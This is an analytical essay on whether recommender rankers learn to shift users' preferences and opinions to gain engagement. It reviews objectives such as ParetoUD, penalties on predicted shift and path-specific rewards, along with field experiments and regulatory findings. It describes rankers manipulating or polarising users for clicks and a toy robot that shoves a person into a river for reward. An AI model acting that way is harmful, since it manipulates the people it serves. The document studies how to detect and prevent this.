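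### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin propose learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Clicks don't reveal these, because they show at most what people like and dislike. Someone who enjoys political arguments but wishes they didn't has a "guilty pleasure", in Ashton and Franklin's terms, and someone who dislikes reports of council meetings but wishes they liked them has a "guilty hatred". People can also be glad of what they like or dislike.

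Ashton and Franklin treat preferences about future tastes separately from guilty pleasures, because people don't always wish to lose a guilty pleasure. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A feed that catered only to his present taste wouldn't help him change it. People also care about how their preferences change. A user might be happy to become interested in politics by reading about it, but object to a feed that used their fears to get them there.

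Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone can't solve the problem, because two users may change in the same way for the same causal reasons, but only one may welcome it. They suggest that a recommender that can predict how an item would change a user should ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about what a film contains.

Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but events such as a serious illness can change them. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might change a user's meta-preferences and then appear to have consent for everything else, though nobody knows how easy this would be.

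### Choosing which preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine the problem using a dynamic reward Markov decision process, an extension of the Markov decision process in which the person's reward function can change. It has a variable θ for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

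gives the probability of the next state and the next θ after action a. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same slate can be good by Nora's earlier standards and bad by her later ones. A designer therefore has to decide which θ should judge each slate.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob gives the first one a value of −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at 100. If doing nothing has a value of 0, showing him theories breaks even after two steps and does better after three. A system that adds up the values Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him, although he didn't want this beforehand. No policy is best by both his original and his new preferences.

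We can't tell from the mathematics whether Bob's earlier or later judgement is right. If the system had offered violin lessons instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers could apply to someone who hated practising at first and later loved it, and most of us would trust the later judgement.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose preferences judge the outcome | Main weakness |
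|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can favour making people easier to please. |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It ignores every earlier objection. |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can prevent people from changing their minds. |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people to develop better preferences than these. |
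| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave their natural development unchanged | It may permit little except inaction. |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, with no credit for later steps | Clickbait can still be optimal, and the system is less capable. |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it. |
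| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | It may permit only inaction. |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come closest to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Judging everything by initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that those preferences will last. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that maximises reward based on his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He then finds he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because its reward still depends on his original ambition.

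Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the accepted policies, it chooses one that cannot be improved under one set of preferences without scoring lower under another.

Suppose that for Nora's feed "doing nothing" means showing local and political posts equally often. Her original preferences give this feed 0.4 clicks per post, the average of 0.5 for local posts and 0.3 for political ones. Her later preferences also give it 0.4, the average of 0.2 for local posts and 0.6 for political ones. More political posts would lower the score by her original preferences, and fewer would lower it by her later ones. ParetoUD protects both sets of preferences and doesn't choose between them, so the mix can't change. The feed could still choose better-written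 posts of both kinds.

### Penalising predicted shifts

A platform could predict how a new ranker would change its users' preferences and penalise the ranker for shifting them too far from a chosen baseline. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops a way to do this using records of the items users were shown and what they chose.

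Their model estimates a user's current preferences from the user's history. The designer must supply a separate rule that converts these preferences into the chance of the user choosing each item on a slate. Training adjusts the model until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. To test a new ranker, the researchers let it produce a slate, use the model to predict the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat. This estimates how the user's preferences would develop under a ranker that no real user has seen.

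They call a shift "safe" if they have some reason to trust it, and use two baselines: the user's initial preferences and those the user would develop under random slates. Ideally, they would have liked to know how preferences would develop if users could consider all the available content for themselves, but nobody can collect such data. The ranker then maximises

engagement + ν₁ × (value by initial preferences) + ν₂ × (value by random-feed preferences),

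where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights that the designer chooses.

With both weights set to 1 and the random feed as Nora's neutral feed, a political feed scores 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.3. A local feed that left her interests unchanged would score 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.45, which is higher even though the political feed gets more clicks.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. All the users started in roughly the same place. The researchers made users' choices less random in two other parts of the circle, so a ranker could get more engagement by moving users there. Users also tended to adopt preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. The training and validation data contained 10,000 histories of ten steps each. The table gives the results for rankers trained directly on the simulated users.

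| Ranker | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but the items users chose would have been worth almost nothing to them by their initial preferences. The penalty kept preferences much closer to both baselines and reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. When the researchers trained the ranker on the learned user model instead, the penalised version still had a far higher sum than the unpenalised one, 15.52 compared with 3.36. The learned model overestimated the sum for the original unpenalised ranker, giving 8.91 instead of 6.33, but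 its estimate for the penalised one was still higher.

The higher sums show that the training worked, but not that users were better off, because the penalised rankers were trained to maximise that sum. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would exploit the incentive, and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. Assuming the wrong rule for how people choose would distort the estimates, although the method still worked fairly well with one such error.

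Ashton and Franklin approve of penalising the wrong kind of shift but object to defining natural shifts by random slates. If Nora wanted to become better informed about politics, the penalty would make the feed less likely to help her.

### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar and colleagues instead leave the user's preferences free to change but give the system no credit for changing them. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust an engineer to write down which beliefs a feed should encourage.

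Suppose a feed serves Nora for two periods of six months. Three paths lead from the slates in the first period to reward:

- slates → clicks in the first period
- slates → whether Nora stays → clicks in the second period
- slates → Nora's interests → clicks in the second period

A path-specific objective counts the effects along some paths and ignores the rest. Here the designer keeps the paths through immediate clicks and staying, because building loyalty through good service is acceptable. The designer removes the path through Nora's interests by calculating reward in the second period from the interests she would have had after a default slate, instead of her actual interests.

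Suppose Nora has a 0.9 chance of staying after six months of political posts and a 0.6 chance after six months of local ones. If she stays, the feed shows whichever topic she is more likely to click on. The default leaves her initial interests unchanged. The expected clicks per post, added over the two periods, are:

| Objective | Political posts first | Local posts first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.84 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 |
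| Path-specific | 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 |

The ordinary objective favours political posts because they change Nora's interests. The path-specific objective favours local posts because it doesn't count that change towards the score. But if her chance of staying after local posts were 0.4, their score would fall to 0.70 and the path-specific objective would favour political posts too. The feed would then show political posts because she is more likely to stay after seeing them, and her interests would change as a side effect.

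Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because it calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path. A feed with a path-specific objective would likewise respond to Nora's interest in politics if something other than the feed had caused that interest.

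To set a default baseline for a user's interests, designers can simulate how those interests would develop under a trusted policy, assume a rule for how interests usually change, or hold them fixed. When effects last for more than one step, experiments alone can't isolate those that follow the chosen causal paths. For example, no A/B test can let political posts affect a user's loyalty while preventing them from affecting her interests, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

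Farquhar and colleagues tested all three baselines in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed. They changed only the score that population-based training used to decide which recommenders to copy. All three reduced the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. The trusted-policy baseline, which in this test chose topics at random, worked slightly better than the other two. Context swapping also reduced the drift at first, but eventually produced more of it.

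None of the baselines stopped the drift completely, since even random recommendations cause some drift in this simulation. The method is safe only if the delicate part of the environment is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter many different influences, but they consider stability hard to prove.

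### Freezing the user model

A simpler design learns a model of a user's preferences, freezes it, and rewards the ranker for the engagement the model predicts. A model learned from Nora's first weeks predicts 0.5 clicks for a local post and 0.3 for a political one, even if the feed later changes her interests, so changing them can't increase the ranker's reward. Farquhar and colleagues show that this design is equivalent to a path-specific objective that holds preferences fixed.

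A frozen model becomes out of date. If the town's main employer closes and Nora starts following industrial policy, the model will still favour local posts. Updating it brings it closer to her present interests, but those interests include any changes the feed has already caused. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that even regular retraining may not release someone from preferences that a system has locked in, because the person may ask for more of the same.

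### Asking users and giving them control

Platforms could also ask people what they want. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. Nora's answer to the first question would give a baseline that doesn't depend on her clicks. But a platform that earns money from her attention may have little reason to act if she says she wants to use it less.

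Kanwal and Tran argue that measuring people's preferences, for example with a survey, can change them. They cite evidence that people's answers depend on the wording and order of questions, and on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. Nora might say yes to being "better informed about politics" and also to seeing "fewer political arguments", and the platform would then have to decide which answer to follow.

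Brown favours feeds that users can control and that explain their recommendations, partly because people may draw false conclusions about themselves from an opaque feed. Nora might assume she has become political when the ranker was only showing her what similar users clicked on. Ashton and Franklin suggest telling users what the system has inferred. If it infers from a few films that someone likes 1970s musicals, that person could confirm or correct it, and the system could treat a wrong guess as an anomaly.

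*Compass* (2026) builds such controls into the feed itself. A user names a kind of content and chooses "See More" or "Avoid", and the system drafts a list of what the choice covers. When a user dislikes a video, *Compass* suggests a preference that the user can create right away. Users can refine their preferences as they browse, see how the system has acted on them, and manage them all on one page. Nora could ask for more local news even while still clicking on politics. But the controls depend on her noticing the change and caring enough to act, and she may miss a gradual shift.

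Some users already resist a feed's influence without special controls. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically, and models users who ignore some recommendations to protect their "innate preferences". It assumes that opinions tend to return to a baseline after a temporary change, so users can recover by consuming less recommended content. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) also allows users to reject a recommendation and find something themselves, but it tries to reduce harm through the recommender's policy, looking for one that does well once preferences have settled. If Nora no longer looks for local news herself, ignoring political recommendations may only lead her to read less.

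## What deployed ranking systems have been shown to change

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell claims that real feeds already change their users to get more clicks. He argues that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks can do better by making users' preferences more predictable than by just showing them what they like. People with extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm will tend to make its users more extreme. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

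Predictable users are valuable to a ranker because it can choose what to show them. Suppose Ana clicks on politics and sport posts with probability 0.3 each, while Ben clicks on politics with probability 0.6 and never on sport. A feed that showed both topics equally often would get 0.3 clicks per post from each. A ranker that can predict their clicks would show Ben only politics and get 0.6 from him, but it could get no more than 0.3 from Ana. Predictability isn't enough on its own, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but gives the ranker no clicks.

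Russell's argument combines three claims:

- Feeds change what people want, believe or do.
- These changes lead people to click, watch or return more later.
- Rankers learned to cause the changes because of that later engagement.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a feed could make people angrier and drive them away, or make them keener users by accident. A sceptic can also accept that a ranker might learn to change people but doubt that any has. Changing people is hard, so doing it may gain little compared with showing them what they would click on anyway, and the gain may be too small to affect what the ranker learns.

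### Turning the ranking off and on

The largest early tests took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, and their results appeared in 2023. Academics working with Meta replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. The change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments showed users fewer posts from politically like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. Neither change reduced polarisation, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread.

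Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest why researchers might find no effect from switching a ranker off even if the ranker does affect users. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table gives the effects in percentage points, each compared with similar users who kept their original feed.

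| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. It didn't change which party they supported or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other).

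The results for switching on the algorithmic feed come from only about 1,200 people, and some confidence intervals nearly reach zero, such as the one for Republican priorities (0.7 to 8.7 points). The group that began on the algorithmic feed was three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain why switching it off had no effect. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the others in ways that made them easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but acknowledge that they could not rule out differences in personality.

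The researchers think the accounts people followed partly explain this result. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists. If these participants had then used a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of those who had never switched.

Suppose a ranker leads each new user to follow ten political accounts, and people rarely unfollow anyone. If researchers then switch half the users to a chronological feed, both halves still see posts from the accounts they followed. The experiment may then find no effect on opinions, even if those accounts changed everyone's opinions in the first year. Leaving a platform also removes the followed accounts, which may be why an experiment that paid people to deactivate Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation.

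X's ranking therefore probably changed some users' opinions and which accounts they followed. It also increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among users who switched to the algorithmic feed, but the experiment doesn't show that the new opinions contributed to this increase. The feed may simply have been more entertaining.

### Changing the order of a feed

Researchers can also change a ranking without a platform's help, using a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them. Piccardi and colleagues used one on X to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that after ten days with fewer such posts near the top, the gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties was 2.1 degrees smaller on a 100-point scale.

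Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X. Their experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people who used these sites on a desktop computer. The control group kept each platform's own ranking, and the other participants each got one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material.
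- One replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with posts that a language model expected both sides to value.
- One added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources.

On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. This change is small, but it equals about two and a half years of growth in the gap, which has widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

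Three of the alternatives added or replaced posts, which a ranker with a fixed list of candidates cannot do. However, the version that moved posts up and down by tone was one of two that individually reduced polarisation significantly. Together with Piccardi and colleagues' result, this is good evidence that order alone can change how people feel about the other party.

The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether polarised users are worth more to a platform. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If making people more hostile were the main way to keep them engaged, reducing hostility should have reduced use on all three. But the posts in the feed also changed, so these figures reflect both the new feed's immediate appeal and any effect of changes in how users felt about politics.

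People can engage more with posts without liking them. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with its users' stated preferences. They found that users often felt angry or sad when they saw recommended political posts, and that users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose for them. Participants given Stray and colleagues' alternatives reported slightly fewer positive experiences than the control group.

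### Separating the ranking from the user's choices

A person's feed may be full of fitness videos because they follow fitness accounts or because the ranker added the videos. Audits try to separate the two causes by using automated accounts whose behaviour the researcher controls, or by comparing what the same person sees under different rankings.

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment included an audit of this kind. For each participant, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that each feed would show at the same moment, so only the feed differed.

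| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The comparison assumes that people choose whom to follow independently of the algorithm, but the same experiment found that the algorithm influences those choices. An audit at a single moment can therefore attribute past effects of the ranking to the user's own taste.

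Researchers have studied TikTok, where people mostly watch videos from accounts they don't follow, by asking users to donate their viewing histories. One analysis of such histories attributed 30% to 50% of the first 1,000 videos shown to a new account to interests the platform had inferred, according to Tubefilter's *Between 30% and 50% of videos TikTok shows users* (2024). In a larger collection, from more than 1,000 users, average daily watch time roughly doubled in six months, according to YPulse's *Once TikTok’s algorithm learns users’ vibe* (2025). Russell's argument would predict this increase. But there was no comparison group, and people who are starting to enjoy an app would watch more of it even if it had not changed them.

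YouTube has received similar attention over worries that it leads people towards ever more extreme videos. Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with. Experiments on imitation platforms allow closer control over what people see, but Stray and colleagues call the results inconclusive and warn that they may not apply to real use.

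Models can also estimate what would happen if a whole platform changed its feed at once. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models which posts users see separately from whether they share them. It estimates that a chronological feed for everyone would reduce sharing by an average of 1.5 retweets per user. In the model, a user on a chronological feed sees only posts from accounts they have retweeted before, so the whole effect comes from how attention is divided among familiar accounts. Engagement would increase in about a third of months, so a short experiment's result might depend on when it took place.

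### What short experiments can miss

A test that finds no effect after a few weeks doesn't rule out a slow one. Suppose a feed shifts an attitude by 0.005 standard deviations a week. After seven weeks the total is 0.035, well inside the margin of error of roughly 0.085 for Gauthier and colleagues' index of political attitudes. At the same rate, the shift would reach 0.52 after two years, more than four times the effect they found for switching the algorithm on. But effects may also fade as people get used to a feed, and the short test doesn't support either prediction.

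Experiments on individuals also leave everyone else's feed unchanged. A participant with a calmer feed still talks to friends who use the ordinary one and reads posts by people who want to rank highly in it. Stray and colleagues expect that their alternative rankings would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, but their experiment could not test this.

Even a clear effect on users wouldn't show that a ranker had learned to produce it. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and X's published formula scores posts by predicted responses. If conservative activists attract many likes and replies, a ranker that only predicts immediate responses will promote them, and some readers will change their opinions as a side effect. The preferences of X's owner could also play a part, though Gauthier and colleagues note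 that the platform's ranking already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

A learned strategy would differ from this side effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender gave up clicks from users it could polarise and followed the preferences of users it couldn't. None of the field experiments tested for this pattern, and doing so would require the platform's own predictions of how likely each user was to click.

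### Creators who adapt to the ranking

Rankers also influence the people who make the items they rank. Suppose a feed scores posts by likes and replies, and a like counts 1. For every 100 readers, a publisher's restrained articles get 10 likes and 1 reply, while its provocative ones get 6 likes and 3 replies. The restrained articles score higher, by 11 to 9, if a reply also counts 1, but the provocative ones score higher, by 36 to 20, if a reply counts 10. Once a reply counts more than 2, the publisher has a reason to make its articles more provocative.

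Personalised rankings can also support variety among creators. In a hypothetical market, 6,000 readers prefer national news, 4,000 prefer local news, and ten publishers each cover one or the other. If the feed gives every reader the kind they prefer and divides readers equally among its publishers, the market settles with six national publishers and four local ones, each with 1,000 readers. A local publisher that switched to national news would have only about 857 readers (6,000/7). But if the feed shows everyone whatever is most popular overall, local publishers lose their readers and have to switch. Readers who prefer local news may then click on national news because there is nothing else, and in the click log this will look like a change in taste.

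The best-known real case is Facebook's 2018 decision to favour posts that started conversations among friends and family. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021 included complaints from European political parties that the change had pushed them towards more negative messages. These complaints are direct testimony about how creators responded, but the parties had an interest in blaming Facebook, and nobody could observe what they would have posted under the old ranking.

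Later updates also changed what people saw on Facebook. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a fall in news visibility to the platform's ranking. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined three updates, including one in 2021 designed to show less political and civic news. It found an immediate, large and lasting effect on the share of political posts in people's feeds. The volume of political posts changed by less than 1 per cent, so the amount of other material must have changed. These figures describe what reached people's feeds and can't show whether creators wrote differently.

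A ranker is even less likely to learn to influence creators than to learn to influence users. If a slate shown to Alice encourages a video maker to produce something that Bob enjoys next month, a training method that treats each user's history separately gives Alice's slate no credit for Bob's clicks. An A/B test in which both groups share a catalogue can also miss much of this benefit, just as it can miss much of the benefit of exploration.

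### What legal findings establish about the objective

Court and regulatory findings about feeds in 2026 mostly concern the company's purpose for them. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms and awarded a young woman 6 million dollars, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. Her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The judge told jurors to disregard the content she had seen because US law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. The verdict therefore provides little evidence about the order in which the platforms showed that content. Both companies said they would appeal, and in June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge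 Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

In August, a New Mexico judge held Meta responsible for a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million. He wrote that the "purpose and effect" of its platforms was to maximise engagement, even at the expense of teenagers' health and safety (L.A. Times, *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*, 2026). He did not order changes to the algorithm, because he thought doing so would probably conflict with constitutional free speech protections and the law on users' posts. Meta said it would appeal.

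The European Commission has examined recommendation in more detail under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* reports that in July the Commission preliminarily found Facebook and Instagram addictive by design, and suggested that Meta make their recommendations less focused on engagement. In November it made a preliminary finding against TikTok's "For You" feed. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more of them.

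The European Commission believes TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. It wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what people ask for, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators analysed internal documents and about 20,000 videos and found that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

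These decisions support the premise that large feeds are optimised for engagement, although the European findings are preliminary and the American ones face appeals. They don't show that training rewards any ranker for changing its users. A loop that responds to viewing time can arise without such a reward, because a system that predicts only the next view would also show more of whatever someone has just watched. One European official told reporters that the investigation had not needed access to the exact algorithm. An investigation without that access may be enough to assess harm to users, but it doesn't establish how training treated their later behaviour.

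### A decisive test

To test whether a ranker has learned to change its users to increase later engagement, a platform would have to compare two rankers that differ only in whether training rewards such changes. Both would have the same network, data and long horizon. One would get credit for all later clicks, while the other would get none for clicks gained by changing users' interests. Engineers could train the second ranker with a path-specific objective like the one Farquhar and colleagues tested. Setting its discount factor γ to 0 instead would be too crude, because that would also remove credit for earning users' trust.

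The platform would then assign users at random and keep each of them with the same ranker for months. At the end, it would move everyone to a common ranker that had learned from neither group's recent data. Invented results might look like this:

| Clicks per post | Credit for changing interests | No credit for changing interests |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Sixth month | 0.47 | 0.42 |
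| After moving to the common ranker | 0.46 | 0.41 |

In this example, the ranker that got credit for changing users' interests gave up clicks at first and gained more later. Its advantage lasted under the common ranker, so most of it came from changes in the users rather than better knowledge of them. Because the rankers differed only in what training rewarded, the results would be strong evidence of a learned strategy. Giving both groups the same surveys and the same few randomly chosen posts could show which interests had changed.

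If users changed equally under both rankers, the change would be a side effect or would have happened anyway. A third group with a chronological feed would help distinguish these explanations. The old ranking would already have influenced which accounts existing users followed, so new users would give a cleaner comparison.

The two main groups would need separate training logs, since otherwise each ranker would learn from users the other had changed. Engineers would also have to avoid choosing versions of either ranker by how many users returned, because that selection could reward changing users even when training didn't. The groups would still share a catalogue, so an effect that worked through creators would reach both. Detecting such an effect would require separate regions with mostly separate creators.

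Detecting small effects requires large groups. Stray and colleagues found an effect on polarisation of 0.027 standard deviations. If the true effect were that size, a simple comparison would need about 21,500 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Measuring people before and after would reduce this number. A large platform could easily find enough users, but outside researchers with a browser extension can't retrain the platform's ranker.

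Platforms already keep some users on different versions of their systems for long periods. TikTok kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according to an internal review that Martin describes. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026) reports that US senators demanded an explanation from the company in August 2026. A test of whether rankers change people would raise the same ethical problem, so it would need informed consent, limits on what either ranker could show and a rule for stopping early.

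## How greater capability changes the answer when the actions stay fixed

The rankers in field experiments mostly learn from click logs, so the results are a poor guide to what a much more capable ranker could do with the same slates. That depends partly on the ceiling, which is the most reward any policy for choosing slates could earn, even with exact knowledge of how every user would respond. The catalogue, the audience and the time people spend in the feed determine the ceiling, and greater capability can only bring a ranker closer to it.

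### Prediction, knowledge and planning

A ranker can become more capable in at least three ways. It can predict users' responses more accurately, have more knowledge of the world beyond its logs, or plan further ahead.

Suppose a video service makes ten recommendations to each user, and its ranker maximises total clicks. Everyone clicks on comedy with probability 0.4 and on anything about cricket with probability 0.1. For half the users, two videos explaining the rules of cricket would permanently raise the chance of a click on match highlights to 0.7. The other half would stay uninterested, and their responses to the two videos would show this. No user in the log has seen both videos.

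| What the ranker has | What it does | Expected clicks per user |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions from the log | Shows comedy to everyone | 4.0 |
| Knowledge of how people become cricket fans, but no planning | Shows comedy to everyone | 4.0 |
| Planning, but no such knowledge | Shows comedy to everyone | 4.0 |
| Knowledge and planning | Tries the two videos on everyone, then returns to comedy if they fail | 4.6 |
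| Knowledge, planning and accurate predictions of who would become a fan | Shows the two videos only to future fans | 4.9 |

The ceiling is 4.9 clicks, so improving the ranker further would gain nothing. The ceiling would fall to 4.0 if the catalogue had no videos explaining cricket, and to 4.18 if only a tenth of users could become fans. If each user saw four recommendations or fewer, creating cricket fans would never beat showing comedy.

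Better prediction can increase or reduce influence. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, selection increased the drift in users only when the learners were more than 60 per cent accurate. But in the break-even example, the accidental influence came from overestimating users' interest in item B, so better prediction would have prevented it.

Broader knowledge might prevent some mistakes about goals. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that broadly trained systems are less likely to make such errors. A ranker with broad knowledge might recognise that people often click on distressing videos without being glad they did. But if its objective is clicks, this wouldn't lower the videos' scores.

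Better planning doesn't lengthen a ranker's horizon either. If only the current click counts, showing the cricket videos doesn't improve the score of even an excellent planner.

### A chess engine and a worldwide feed

As a chess engine trained against itself becomes more capable, it plays better but gains no new means of winning. The rules limit what it can achieve, so even a perfect engine cannot win a drawn position against perfect defence. Knowing about electricity or its owner's habits would not improve its moves, so training does not teach it about them.

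A feed differs because almost any fact about people or current events might help predict a click. Training can therefore reward a ranker for learning about the world outside the feed, but only to the extent that this knowledge improves the ranking.

A large audience can also raise the ceiling out of proportion to its size, because some events happen only when many people act together. Suppose a bank with 2 million customers will fail if 20,000 of them withdraw their savings on the same day, and a post about its troubles leads one in 50 readers to do so. A feed that shows the post to 50,000 customers causes 1,000 withdrawals, which the bank survives, but a feed that shows it to all 2 million causes 40,000, and the bank fails. The failure might then attract clicks from people following the news, though training on separate user histories would give the original slates no credit for those clicks.

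### What a large platform can detect

Large platforms can also learn from effects that small ones would struggle to see. In an A/B test that compares the shares of users who return, p₁ and p₂, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise in retention from 50.0 to 50.1 per cent, the formula gives about 3.9 million users per group. Detecting a rise to 51 per cent would take only about 39,000, because a difference ten times as large requires a hundredth as many users.

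A smaller platform can still learn something from a noisy test. If the true difference were 0.1 points, engineers who kept the version with the higher score would choose correctly about 67 per cent of the time with 100,000 users per group, and more than 99 per cent of the time with 3.9 million. Over many rounds of testing, the large platform would accumulate small gains much more reliably, whether these came from better recommendations or from changes in users.

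Real tests reach this scale. The Pinterest experiment in *Save, Revisit, Retain* ran for two months in 2025 with about 12 million users per group, and measures of active users rose by a statistically significant 0.08 to 0.10 per cent. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on a fifth of Kuaishou's short-video users that raised weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. It describes even a 0.02 per cent gain as highly significant, reflecting millions of additional active users. Millions seems too high, since 0.02 per cent of 400 million daily users is 80,000.

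It is much easier to tell which of two rankers is better than to discover a particular sequence of slates. Kuaishou's 400 million daily users would fill about 100 groups of 3.9 million. But a ranker that fills six places from ten clips twice in a row can do so in 151,200², or about 23 billion, ways. That is far too many to test one by one, so the ranker has to generalise from similar slates.

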